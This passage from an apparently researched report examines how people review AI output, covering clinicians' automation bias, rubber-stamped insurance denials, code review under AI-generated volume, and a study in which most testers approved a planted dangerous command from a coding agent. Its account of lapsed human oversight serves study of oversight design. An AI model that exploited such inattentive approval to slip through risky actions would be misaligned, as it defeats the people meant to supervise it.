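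The participants were hospital clinicians, not specialists in reading X-rays, so some may not have understood what the maps showed. If specialists did better, explanations might still help them notice the model's errors, but would remain a poor safeguard in wards where generalists use the model.

### Doctors and language models

Chatbots can give written explanations and cite sources, which any doctor can read. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 doctors who work in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. The model made enough errors that the researchers did not need to plant any.

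The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers fixed and 23 right ones spoiled. In 48 decisions the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, and the doctors kept their answer in 31. Their view of the citations made a large difference:

| The doctor's view of the citations | Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | Switched to the model's answer when it was right and they were wrong |
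|---|---|---|
| None supported the model's answer | 23 of 25 | 17 of 50 |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 | 93 of 121 |

The doctors examined the evidence, and what they found affected their decisions. They made mistakes mostly when a passage seemed to support a false answer, for instance because it discussed the right disease but did not answer the question. However, the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with misleading citations may also have been harder. And 23 decisions are too few for a precise estimate.

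The same data show why published rates of automation bias differ so much. In 17 decisions, doctors abandoned a right answer to follow a wrong model. That is 35% of the 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, but about 2% of all 736 decisions. Rosbach and colleagues report that pathologists abandoned a right judgment after wrong advice in about 7% of their assessments, and cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%. A low rate across all cases may mean only that the model is seldom wrong, so it is weak evidence of how well people resist wrong advice.

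Training does not remove the problem. A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

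Doctors given unaltered ChatGPT suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial had no group without the course. The course may therefore have helped, but not enough. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether doctors with the flawed suggestions did worse than they would have done alone.

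Clinicians may also follow advice they don't fully trust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment mostly with nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Not all clinicians defer to AI. The paper contrasts its results with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI overall, and a chest X-ray experiment described later found that radiologists gave a model's probabilities too little weight.

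### Would the results hold in ordinary practice?

Experiments plant errors much more often than real systems make them. Sánchez notes that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Rarer errors do less total harm. If a screening tool missed 100 of 1,000 cancers, and readers reacted as they did in Taib and colleagues' experiment, they would find 39 of those 100 instead of 71, a loss of 32. If the tool missed only 20, the loss would be about 6, and the tool might easily make up for it by pointing out cancers that readers would otherwise miss. In a Swedish screening trial, readers found more cancers with AI support than without it.

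But reviewers could also find each error harder to catch when errors are rare, since the frequent errors planted in experiments may keep them unusually alert. Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system may not notice when a software update makes it worse. The experiments may therefore overstate the total harm from wrong advice but understate how often a reviewer would miss a given error.

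Participants may also trust an experimenter's tool more than they would trust one at work. This is a serious objection to the exact figures from Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists had never used the supposed system before and saw it get every early case right. People who work with a real tool for years might learn where it fails. But Taib and colleagues used a commercial product, Chanda and colleagues used a language model's natural errors, and both found that wrong output led people to give fewer right answers. Familiarity might shrink the effect, but an artificial tool cannot be its only cause. The effect is not limited to AI either. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

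Experience with a tool helps only if people learn from its results. *Doctors continued to trust erroneous AI prompts despite recovery data* (Khusainov, 2026, in Russian) describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 doctors. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI system classed each fictional patient as more or less likely to respond to the drug, and after each decision the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following the AI's wrong classifications even as the outcomes contradicted them, and in one experiment they did not recognise that the drug had no effect.

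Finally, a mistake on an old mammogram or an invented case harms nobody, so participants may take less care than they would with a patient. This should matter less when researchers compare the same people with and without AI, because their unaided decisions had no consequences either. Higher stakes could still change how much they defer to the model. Dratsch suggests, in RSNA's article, that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. Accountability could also increase this bias if disagreeing with the model is legally risky. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who do so could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who fears this has a reason to accept the model's answer even if it looks wrong to them.

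## How closely do reviewers check under everyday workloads?

Participants in an experiment usually have a few dozen cases and nothing else to do. Reviewers at work have queues and other duties, so they must decide how much effort to put into each case. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this decision for a recruiter who sees an AI system's opinion of each job applicant. The recruiter can accept the opinion without effort or study the application, which takes effort but always reveals the right answer.

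A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, a wrong one is worth 0, and checking costs C, which is less than 1/2. Let P be the probability that the applicant is good, given the AI's output. If the recruiter simply goes with the likelier answer, it will be right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. Checking is worth 1 − C for certain. The recruiter therefore checks only when:

C < P < 1 − C

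Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI leaves the recruiter 80% sure about every applicant, accepting is worth 0.80 and checking is worth 0.90, so the recruiter checks everyone and makes no mistakes. If a better AI leaves the recruiter 95% sure, accepting is worth 0.95 and checking is still worth 0.90, so the recruiter checks nobody and gets 5% of applicants wrong. A perfect AI would bring the errors back to zero. Joint accuracy in the model is therefore U-shaped, and is lowest somewhere between a useless AI and a perfect one.

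The recruiter in this example is behaving sensibly, because the better AI raises the recruiter's payoff, after subtracting effort, from 0.90 to 0.95. The employer loses because it suffers from the bad hires and gains nothing from the recruiter's reduced effort. Dell'Acqua also proves that algorithm aversion helps in this model, since a recruiter who underrates the AI checks more often.

Both results depend on the assumption that checking always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua notes that with imperfect checking the curve would look more like a J, so a very good AI would lead to better decisions than a useless one. Extra checking can then also do harm. A recruiter whose own assessments are right 75% of the time will usually make decisions worse by choosing them over the assessments of an AI that is right 95% of the time.

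### Recruiters with better and worse advice

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform and gave each of them 44 résumés for a software job. Recruiters judged whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a set level, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested its respondents' mathematical skills, so the right answers were known.

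Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, a perfect AI, or one of two imperfect AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practiced on the first 12 résumés and received feedback. The results below cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy alone | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per résumé |
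|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the worst AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each résumé than the others, which supports the idea that people adjust their effort to the quality of the advice. But recruiters with the 85% AI were not clearly faster than recruiters with no AI. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people take more care when warned about a mediocre tool than that they take less care when given a good one.

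The paper's more surprising claim is that recruiters made better decisions with the worse AI. The difference in accuracy was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference was larger on a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but it was still only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05).

The 85% accurate AI would also have done about ten percentage points better alone than the recruiters who used it. They lost accuracy by overriding it too often, since they were poor at judging mathematical ability from a résumé. Recruiters with the perfect AI had been told that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they wrongly rejected about 15% of its recommendations. In this experiment, this automation neglect reduced accuracy more than any lack of effort did.

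### A second per insurance claim

Reviewers may also check very little because their employer designed the job that way. In many American states, a health insurer's doctors must review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed such refusals in batches without opening patients' files.

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis code. If the pair is not on an approved list, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told reporters. According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

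A rough calculation that doesn't rely on the 1.2-second figure also suggests that review was very fast. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if this doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, they would have spent an average of less than 10 seconds on each claim.

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, is used only after patients have been treated, and results in denials of less than 1% of all claims. It said the software matches codes and doesn't use artificial intelligence. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. PxDx is much simpler than a predictive model, but the doctor is in the same position as any other reviewer who receives a recommendation.

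Cigna also says, on a page of facts about the process, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that medical directors review those whose codes do not match. The 94% is compatible with ProPublica's numbers. If 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx would have handled about 5 million claims in the two months. But the 94% doesn't measure how closely doctors check, because they never see the claims that the software pays. It would be more useful to know how often a doctor declined to sign a denial, but neither Cigna's replies nor ProPublica's reports give that figure.

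The speed of the work and former employees' accounts strongly suggest that reviewers were rubber-stamping denials, but they don't show how many of the denials were wrong. In one clear error, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a patient's deficiency, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Appeals can't give an overall error rate, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica later reported that about 80% of appealed denials under Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned, but those denials were for requests for approval before treatment, which PxDx does not handle.

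The reviews were fast largely for financial reasons. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small claims because that was cheaper than reviewing them. PxDx lowered the cost of denying these claims. In 2014, the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the system would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If doctors had opened each file, the review could have cost more than it saved.

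Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). Patients in similar lawsuits often struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*.

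The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let some plaintiffs argue that Cigna had broken its duties under plans that promised a medical director's decision. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, he rejected Cigna's view that it was enough if a medical director "pushes the button". A judge must assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what the doctors did.

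The case is still open. In August 2026, the two sides said in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that they had mostly finished exchanging documents, and they proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027.

California law already allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse a request for care as medically unnecessary. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) reports that the judge let a claim based on this law go ahead, and that several state legislatures were then considering bills on AI in coverage decisions. Doctors at Cigna were already signing the denials, so a law that required only a doctor's signature would change little there.

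### Approving an AI agent's commands

People who supervise AI agents also face long runs of small approvals. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but that rate alone doesn't show how carefully they check.

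To test how closely reviewers check, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This kind of fatigue also affects loan officers, as described later.

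This is good evidence that many people approve commands without reading them properly. The exact figures may be less reliable, because the testers were not working on their own projects and so had less to lose, and because Anthropic was arguing for replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. But low stakes alone would not explain why refusals became rarer as sessions went on.

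The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed. Also asking people to approve every command would therefore have raised the share caught to only 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful commands, but the study did not test this.

Claude Code users are much more selective about plans, which describe what the agent intends to do, and reject 39% of them. Some of these users may want something different, so the figure does not measure how often users catch errors, but it does show that they don't approve everything by reflex. A plan may be easier to judge than a technical command, and users don't have to approve dozens of plans in an afternoon.

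Many users had already stopped approving each command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and in August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default on most of its non-enterprise plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers use.

In an earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces Anthropic's interpretation that experienced users stop reviewing each action and instead step in when needed.

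The interruptions suggest that experienced users are still paying some attention. Interrupting the agent instead of approving each step would be a sensible use of limited attention, as in the cut-off result of Agrawal and colleagues. But users who no longer approve each step have few other ways to correct the agent, so they could interrupt more often even if they were watching less closely. The rate also does not show whether users interrupt at the right moments, and an interruption can come too late, for example after the agent has deleted data. Part of the shift may be unrelated to trust in the agent's work. A repost of the study, The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes Anthropic's caveat that manual approval was the default setting, so some users may have been changing the setting to suit their preferences.

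### Reviewing twice as much code

Programmers usually also check code later, when a colleague reviews a proposed change before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, monthly changes per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, and AI was writing about 90% of changes.

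The total number of changes tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful work, and the extra changes were approved without comment or received no human review. A reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so the comment rate is only a rough measure of attention.

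The data also show no sign that reviewers were especially careless with AI-written code. Changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

Comments have become rarer elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. People were also less likely to review the AI-assisted changes at all, by a median of about 8 percentage points. The fall in comments on other changes suggests that a general shortage of reviewers' time is part of the cause, although some of those changes may contain undetected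 AI-written code.

Despite the thinner review at the company that He and colleagues studied, developers did not later revert a larger share of changes. They were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The code may have been good enough that most of the lost human review would have made little difference. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

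Reverts are a weak test of review because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change. Revert counts leave out security holes that nobody has found and code that works now but will be hard to maintain. Some faults may also take longer to find if fewer people read the code. AI tools took over much of the reviewing as human review declined, so the steady revert rate cannot show what would have happened if human review had declined with no replacement.

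## Do reviewers know things the model does not?

If a model has already used all the data in a case, even a careful reviewer can do little more than catch its mistakes, and a better model will leave fewer to catch. Private information could give people a more lasting role. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured what such information is worth to radiologists reading chest X-rays, and how well they combine it with a model's predictions. The paper first circulated in 2023, and its latest version dates from August 2026. (Nikhil Agarwal, its lead author, is not the Ajay Agrawal who co-wrote the model of prediction and judgment.)

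The AI in the experiment was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of several findings. Radiologists usually also have the patient's clinical history, which here means the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a cloudy patch in a lung might be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is a likely cause if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if they haven't.

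### Four versions of the same case

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and used the records of 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers separately showed or withheld the patient's history and the AI's probabilities, which made four conditions. For each finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Before starting, they learned that the AI used only the image, read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients.

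The most informative comparison is between the same person's readings of the same image with and without AI, but someone who remembers the first reading may repeat it. The researchers therefore ran three variants:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
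- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it.

Many chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors mostly order further tests for patients they already suspect of being ill, which creates a selective labels problem. Instead of relying on test results, the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai to read all 324 cases with the patients' histories. A finding counted as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the panel. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy patches in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. On average, the panel judged each to be present in about 15% of patients.

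### Useful history and wasted predictions

The AI gave a patient with the finding a higher score than a patient without it 85% of the time. By this measure, it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own estimates raised that rate to 88%, which would beat 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists' estimates therefore contained information that the AI's predictions lacked, though the possible gain over the AI alone was modest.

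Seeing the history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%. Error is the distance between the probability a radiologist gave and the panel's verdict, counted as 0 or 1. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not reduce their average error. It also made them about 4% slower.

The AI's predictions had no effect on average because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its prediction made the radiologists more accurate. When it gave a probability in the middle of the range, they became less accurate and made more wrong decisions. This is odd, because people who used an uncertain prediction correctly, or ignored it, would not do worse on average for having seen it.

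The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it and hurt those who had confidently ruled a finding out. This second pattern is weaker evidence, because someone who happened to give an image a very low score on one reading would probably give it a somewhat higher score on another reading, with or without AI.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) re-analysed the same radiologists' answers on all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions. Their average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Most of the findings are rare, so answering "absent" every time would have matched the panel's verdicts roughly 94% of the time, which is higher than either score.

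Martin's comparison of individual radiologists is more useful. Among those who were equally accurate without AI, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from using AI. Knowing how far to trust their own judgment seems to help people decide when to accept advice, although the study shows only an association.

### How far the readers moved

To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared each radiologist's final estimate with the one that perfect use of the same information would have produced. The comparison is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 90% to odds of 9.

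The AI's output counts as evidence because it is more common in patients with the finding than in patients without it, or the reverse. If an output is nine times as common in patients with the finding, it should multiply the odds by nine, as long as it is independent of what the reader already knows. The researchers allowed readers to give this evidence, and their own, more or less weight than it deserves:

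log(final odds) = b × log(AI's multiplier) + d × log(reader's own odds)

Here b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on the reader's own. Someone who combines independent evidence correctly has b = d = 1. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and automation bias means b is larger. In the version of the equation that best fitted the radiologists' answers, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88.

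Suppose a reader starts at 50% and the AI's evidence multiplies the odds by nine. The right answer is 90%. The reader's own odds are 1, whose logarithm is zero, so d has no effect, and the final odds are 9 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.77. That is a probability of about 64%. The same evidence gives these results for readers who start elsewhere:

| Reader's own estimate | Right answer if the evidence is independent | Estimated reader's answer |
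|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 64% |
| 80% | 97% | 86% |

Underweighting wastes much of the AI's evidence, but it does not explain why seeing a prediction made some answers worse. A reader with b below 1 and d equal to 1 adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If that adjustment carries the estimate across the threshold for acting, a perfect user's larger adjustment would have crossed it too, so the reader changes only decisions that a perfect user would also have changed. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for any threshold. The proof requires d to be exactly 1, and d is estimated at 0.88, which is close to that.

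### Counting the same shadow twice

The radiologists' other error was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen. Both come from the same X-ray, so a shadow that worries the radiologist will often raise the AI's probability too. A radiologist who treats the two as separate evidence counts the shadow twice. Psychologists and economists call a common form of this mistake correlation neglect.

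It can even make people move in the wrong direction. Suppose that 1,000 patients divide up as follows (the numbers are invented, apart from the 15% who have the finding):

| Group | Patients | Patients with the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 150 (15%) |
| AI gives a probability of 30% | 120 | 36 (30%) |
| Reader is suspicious | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Reader is suspicious and AI gives 30% | 80 | 32 (40%) |

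A prediction of 30% is twice the average risk, so on its own it multiplies the odds of the finding by about 2.4. But for a reader who already suspects the finding, it suggests that the shadow is harmless, because the AI gives most suspicious-looking patients who have the finding a much higher probability. That reader should lower their estimate from 60% to 40%.

A reader who treats the prediction as independent and gives it full weight will raise their estimate to 78%. With the estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.88, the reader will raise it to about 64%. Underweighting the AI makes the error smaller here, so radiologists could become less accurate in cases like this if training persuaded them to trust the AI more without teaching them about the overlap.

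The radiologists' answers fit this account. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher estimates on average with it than without it, although a perfect user would have given lower ones. The researchers also sorted the assessments by how a reader who ignores the overlap would move, and compared the radiologists' errors with and without AI in each group:

| How a reader who ignores the overlap would move | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI |
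|---|---|---|
| In the right direction and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| In the right direction but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost zero, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference on average. The researchers used the radiologists' unaided estimates to sort the cases, so noise in those estimates may exaggerate the changes. But the harm from middling predictions also appears when the researchers sort cases only by the AI's output, and this noise can't explain that.

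*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out in theory how the effect of ignoring this overlap depends on its size. If the AI's information overlaps little with the person's, people who make this error still benefit from seeing the prediction. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and a strong one makes them better. With high overlap, the person with the AI's help is never the best decision-maker, and as the AI improves, the best switches from the person alone to the AI alone. At every level of overlap, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better.

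### The person or the AI, but rarely both

If radiologists combined information perfectly, the best arrangement would have only two routes. The AI would handle the easy cases alone, to save the radiologists' time, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction would handle the rest. Because the radiologists did not do this perfectly, Agarwal and colleagues looked for the best rule for assigning cases when there is also a third route, in which the radiologist reads the case without seeing the prediction. The rule chooses the route from the AI's probability alone.

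The researchers estimated the payoffs for this calculation from the radiologists' follow-up recommendations, which implied that the median radiologist considers a false alarm half as bad as a missed finding. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, about what they had paid, and tried a wide range of values for the cost of a missed finding.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a miss costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51%, and in most of these the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. The most accurate rule makes fewer costly errors than having unassisted radiologists read every case, and it saves $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

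Few cases should go to both a radiologist and the AI, because the AI's predictions help radiologists most where the AI does better alone. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its predictions made radiologists more accurate but not faster, and the AI alone was more accurate still. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, and seeing its prediction made them worse. A radiologist who made perfect use of the predictions would still share many cases with the AI. Even then, the AI should handle 21% of cases alone if a miss costs $10,000, because the radiologist's review would not change the decision.

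The result has influenced advice to hospitals. In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol called for radiologists and AI to have separate roles. According to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025), one of their proposals is to let AI handle routine cases alone and send ambiguous or critical ones to radiologists.

However, the calculation treats one finding at a time, while a real X-ray can show several. If a radiologist still has to look at the image for one finding, letting the AI decide another saves little time. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they know the rule sends them only the hard ones.

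### Automation bias and neglect in the same person

These radiologists gave the AI too little weight, yet those in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues often accepted suggestions that were deliberately wrong. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because accepting a wrong suggestion does not prove that a radiologist gave it too much weight.

If a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, a reader should order follow-up when the probability of a finding is above 33%. A reader who puts it at 30% in a patient without the finding therefore correctly decides against follow-up. The AI then gives misleading evidence that multiplies the odds by nine. With a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the reader's own, the estimate rises to about 46%, and the reader orders an unnecessary follow-up. An experiment that measured automation bias by counting right answers abandoned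 after wrong advice would include this case. But if the AI's evidence was independent of the reader's, a reader who correctly gave both full weight would have gone up to 79% and made the same mistake.

The form of the advice may also matter. The chest X-ray readers saw probabilities, so they could tell from a middling number that a prediction was uncertain. The mammography readers saw only a single category, which didn't show how confident the prediction was.

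Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied this second kind of advice. In their online experiment, 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimate. The AI was right 76% of the time, while the participants' first estimates were right 61% of the time.

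The participants left their estimate unchanged 79% of the time. On average, they changed it most when the AI contradicted a view they held confidently, and less when they were unsure. The rule that best fits their average answers implies the following responses to an AI verdict of "more likely over 21". The last column assumes that the AI's verdict was independent of the participant's view and equally accurate for both age groups.

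| Participant's first estimate | Average estimate after the verdict | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 14% |
| 50% | 57% | 76% |

The same people gave the AI too much weight when they were confident that it was wrong and too little when they had no strong view. A single average weight hides this difference. When Kovach and colleagues estimated one for their participants, it also indicated automation neglect. They then re-examined the radiologists' data and found signs of the same pattern where the AI was fairly certain. Dratsch and colleagues did not ask their readers for probabilities, so nobody can check whether this pattern explains the mammography results.

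Participants updated their views in much the same way whether or not they learned how accurate the AI was. People cannot learn from an overall accuracy figure how to treat a particular verdict, or how much of that verdict rests on something they have already noticed.

People may also change how much weight they give a tool as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the positive flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully.

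Some of the radiologists' overrides were probably mistakes. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the software had not flagged. In 54% of these follow-up scans, the radiologist and the software agreed that there was no clot. Treatment may have dissolved some clots in the meantime, so 54% is not an error rate.

### How much depends on the panel

The chest X-ray results also depend on whom the researchers count as right. They repeated their analysis with other standards, including one based on the average answers of the other radiologists in the experiment:

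| Standard | Share of radiologists the AI beats | Effect of history on average error |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 78% | −0.009 |
| Panel, only where its verdict was clear | 61% | −0.004 |
| Other participants who saw the history | 43% | −0.014 |
| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +0.003 |

The AI looks better than most radiologists when judged against the panel's answers, but slightly worse than the typical radiologist when judged against those of other participating radiologists. The second standard may favour the radiologists because it includes mistakes they tend to share. But the panel may also be wrong, so the claim that AI outperforms radiologists is less secure than the 78% figure makes it seem.

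The benefit of the history is just as uncertain, because it is clear only when the people who set the standard had also read the history. The second and fourth effects are too small to distinguish from zero. The history may really reveal what is wrong with a patient, in which case a standard based on the X-ray alone would miss some of the benefit. But if a doctor has written "suspected pneumonia", everyone who reads the note may lean towards pneumonia and so agree more with each other, whether or not they are right. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

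In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of written reasoning by people reading chest X-rays, readings that mentioned the clinical context were more accurate. The advantage was largest, at 16 percentage points, for collapsed lungs, one of the findings that the referring doctor's note often names or strongly implies. Among people reading the same image, however, the overall advantage of those who mentioned the context almost disappeared.

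The estimated weights are also less certain than the rest of the analysis, because a radiologist who sets the slider to 30% may not mean that three in ten such patients have the finding. When Agarwal and colleagues first converted each radiologist's own estimates into the frequencies that the panel's verdicts implied, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, leaving hardly any automation neglect. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best, so the evidence that they double-count is stronger than the evidence that they underweight the AI.

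### A history that a model could read too

CheXpert dates from 2019, and newer models may be more accurate or make different mistakes. But general-purpose models have not clearly overtaken radiologists. In August 2026, The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reported on a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. The test penalises confident errors and lets models answer "I don't know". Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model scored 758. These models are not specialised image classifiers like CheXpert, so their scores do not show how a newer classifier would do in the experiment.

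A more basic limit is that the model in the experiment lacked the history, which was text and numbers on a screen, only because nobody had given it to the model. Agarwal and colleagues explain that such records are hard to use for training because someone has to remove identifying details from the notes by hand. The obstacles are cost and law, and reviewers may lose their advantage if those are overcome.

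Models can use such information. In *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026), a model that saw only the doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray predicted the findings better than one that saw two X-ray images. But the study took the right answers from the reports of radiologists who may have read the same text, so it may have the same problem as the chest X-ray experiment, which rewarded agreement among people who saw the same note.

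A model given the patient's history may still combine it poorly with the image. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* tested models that are now old and found that clinical context raised diagnostic accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0% but also turned some right answers into wrong ones. The models often relied on the text more than the image. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) found that models reading chest X-rays also tended to rely more on the text, and that irrelevant history could sway them. For now, a radiologist may be better at knowing which parts of the history matter.

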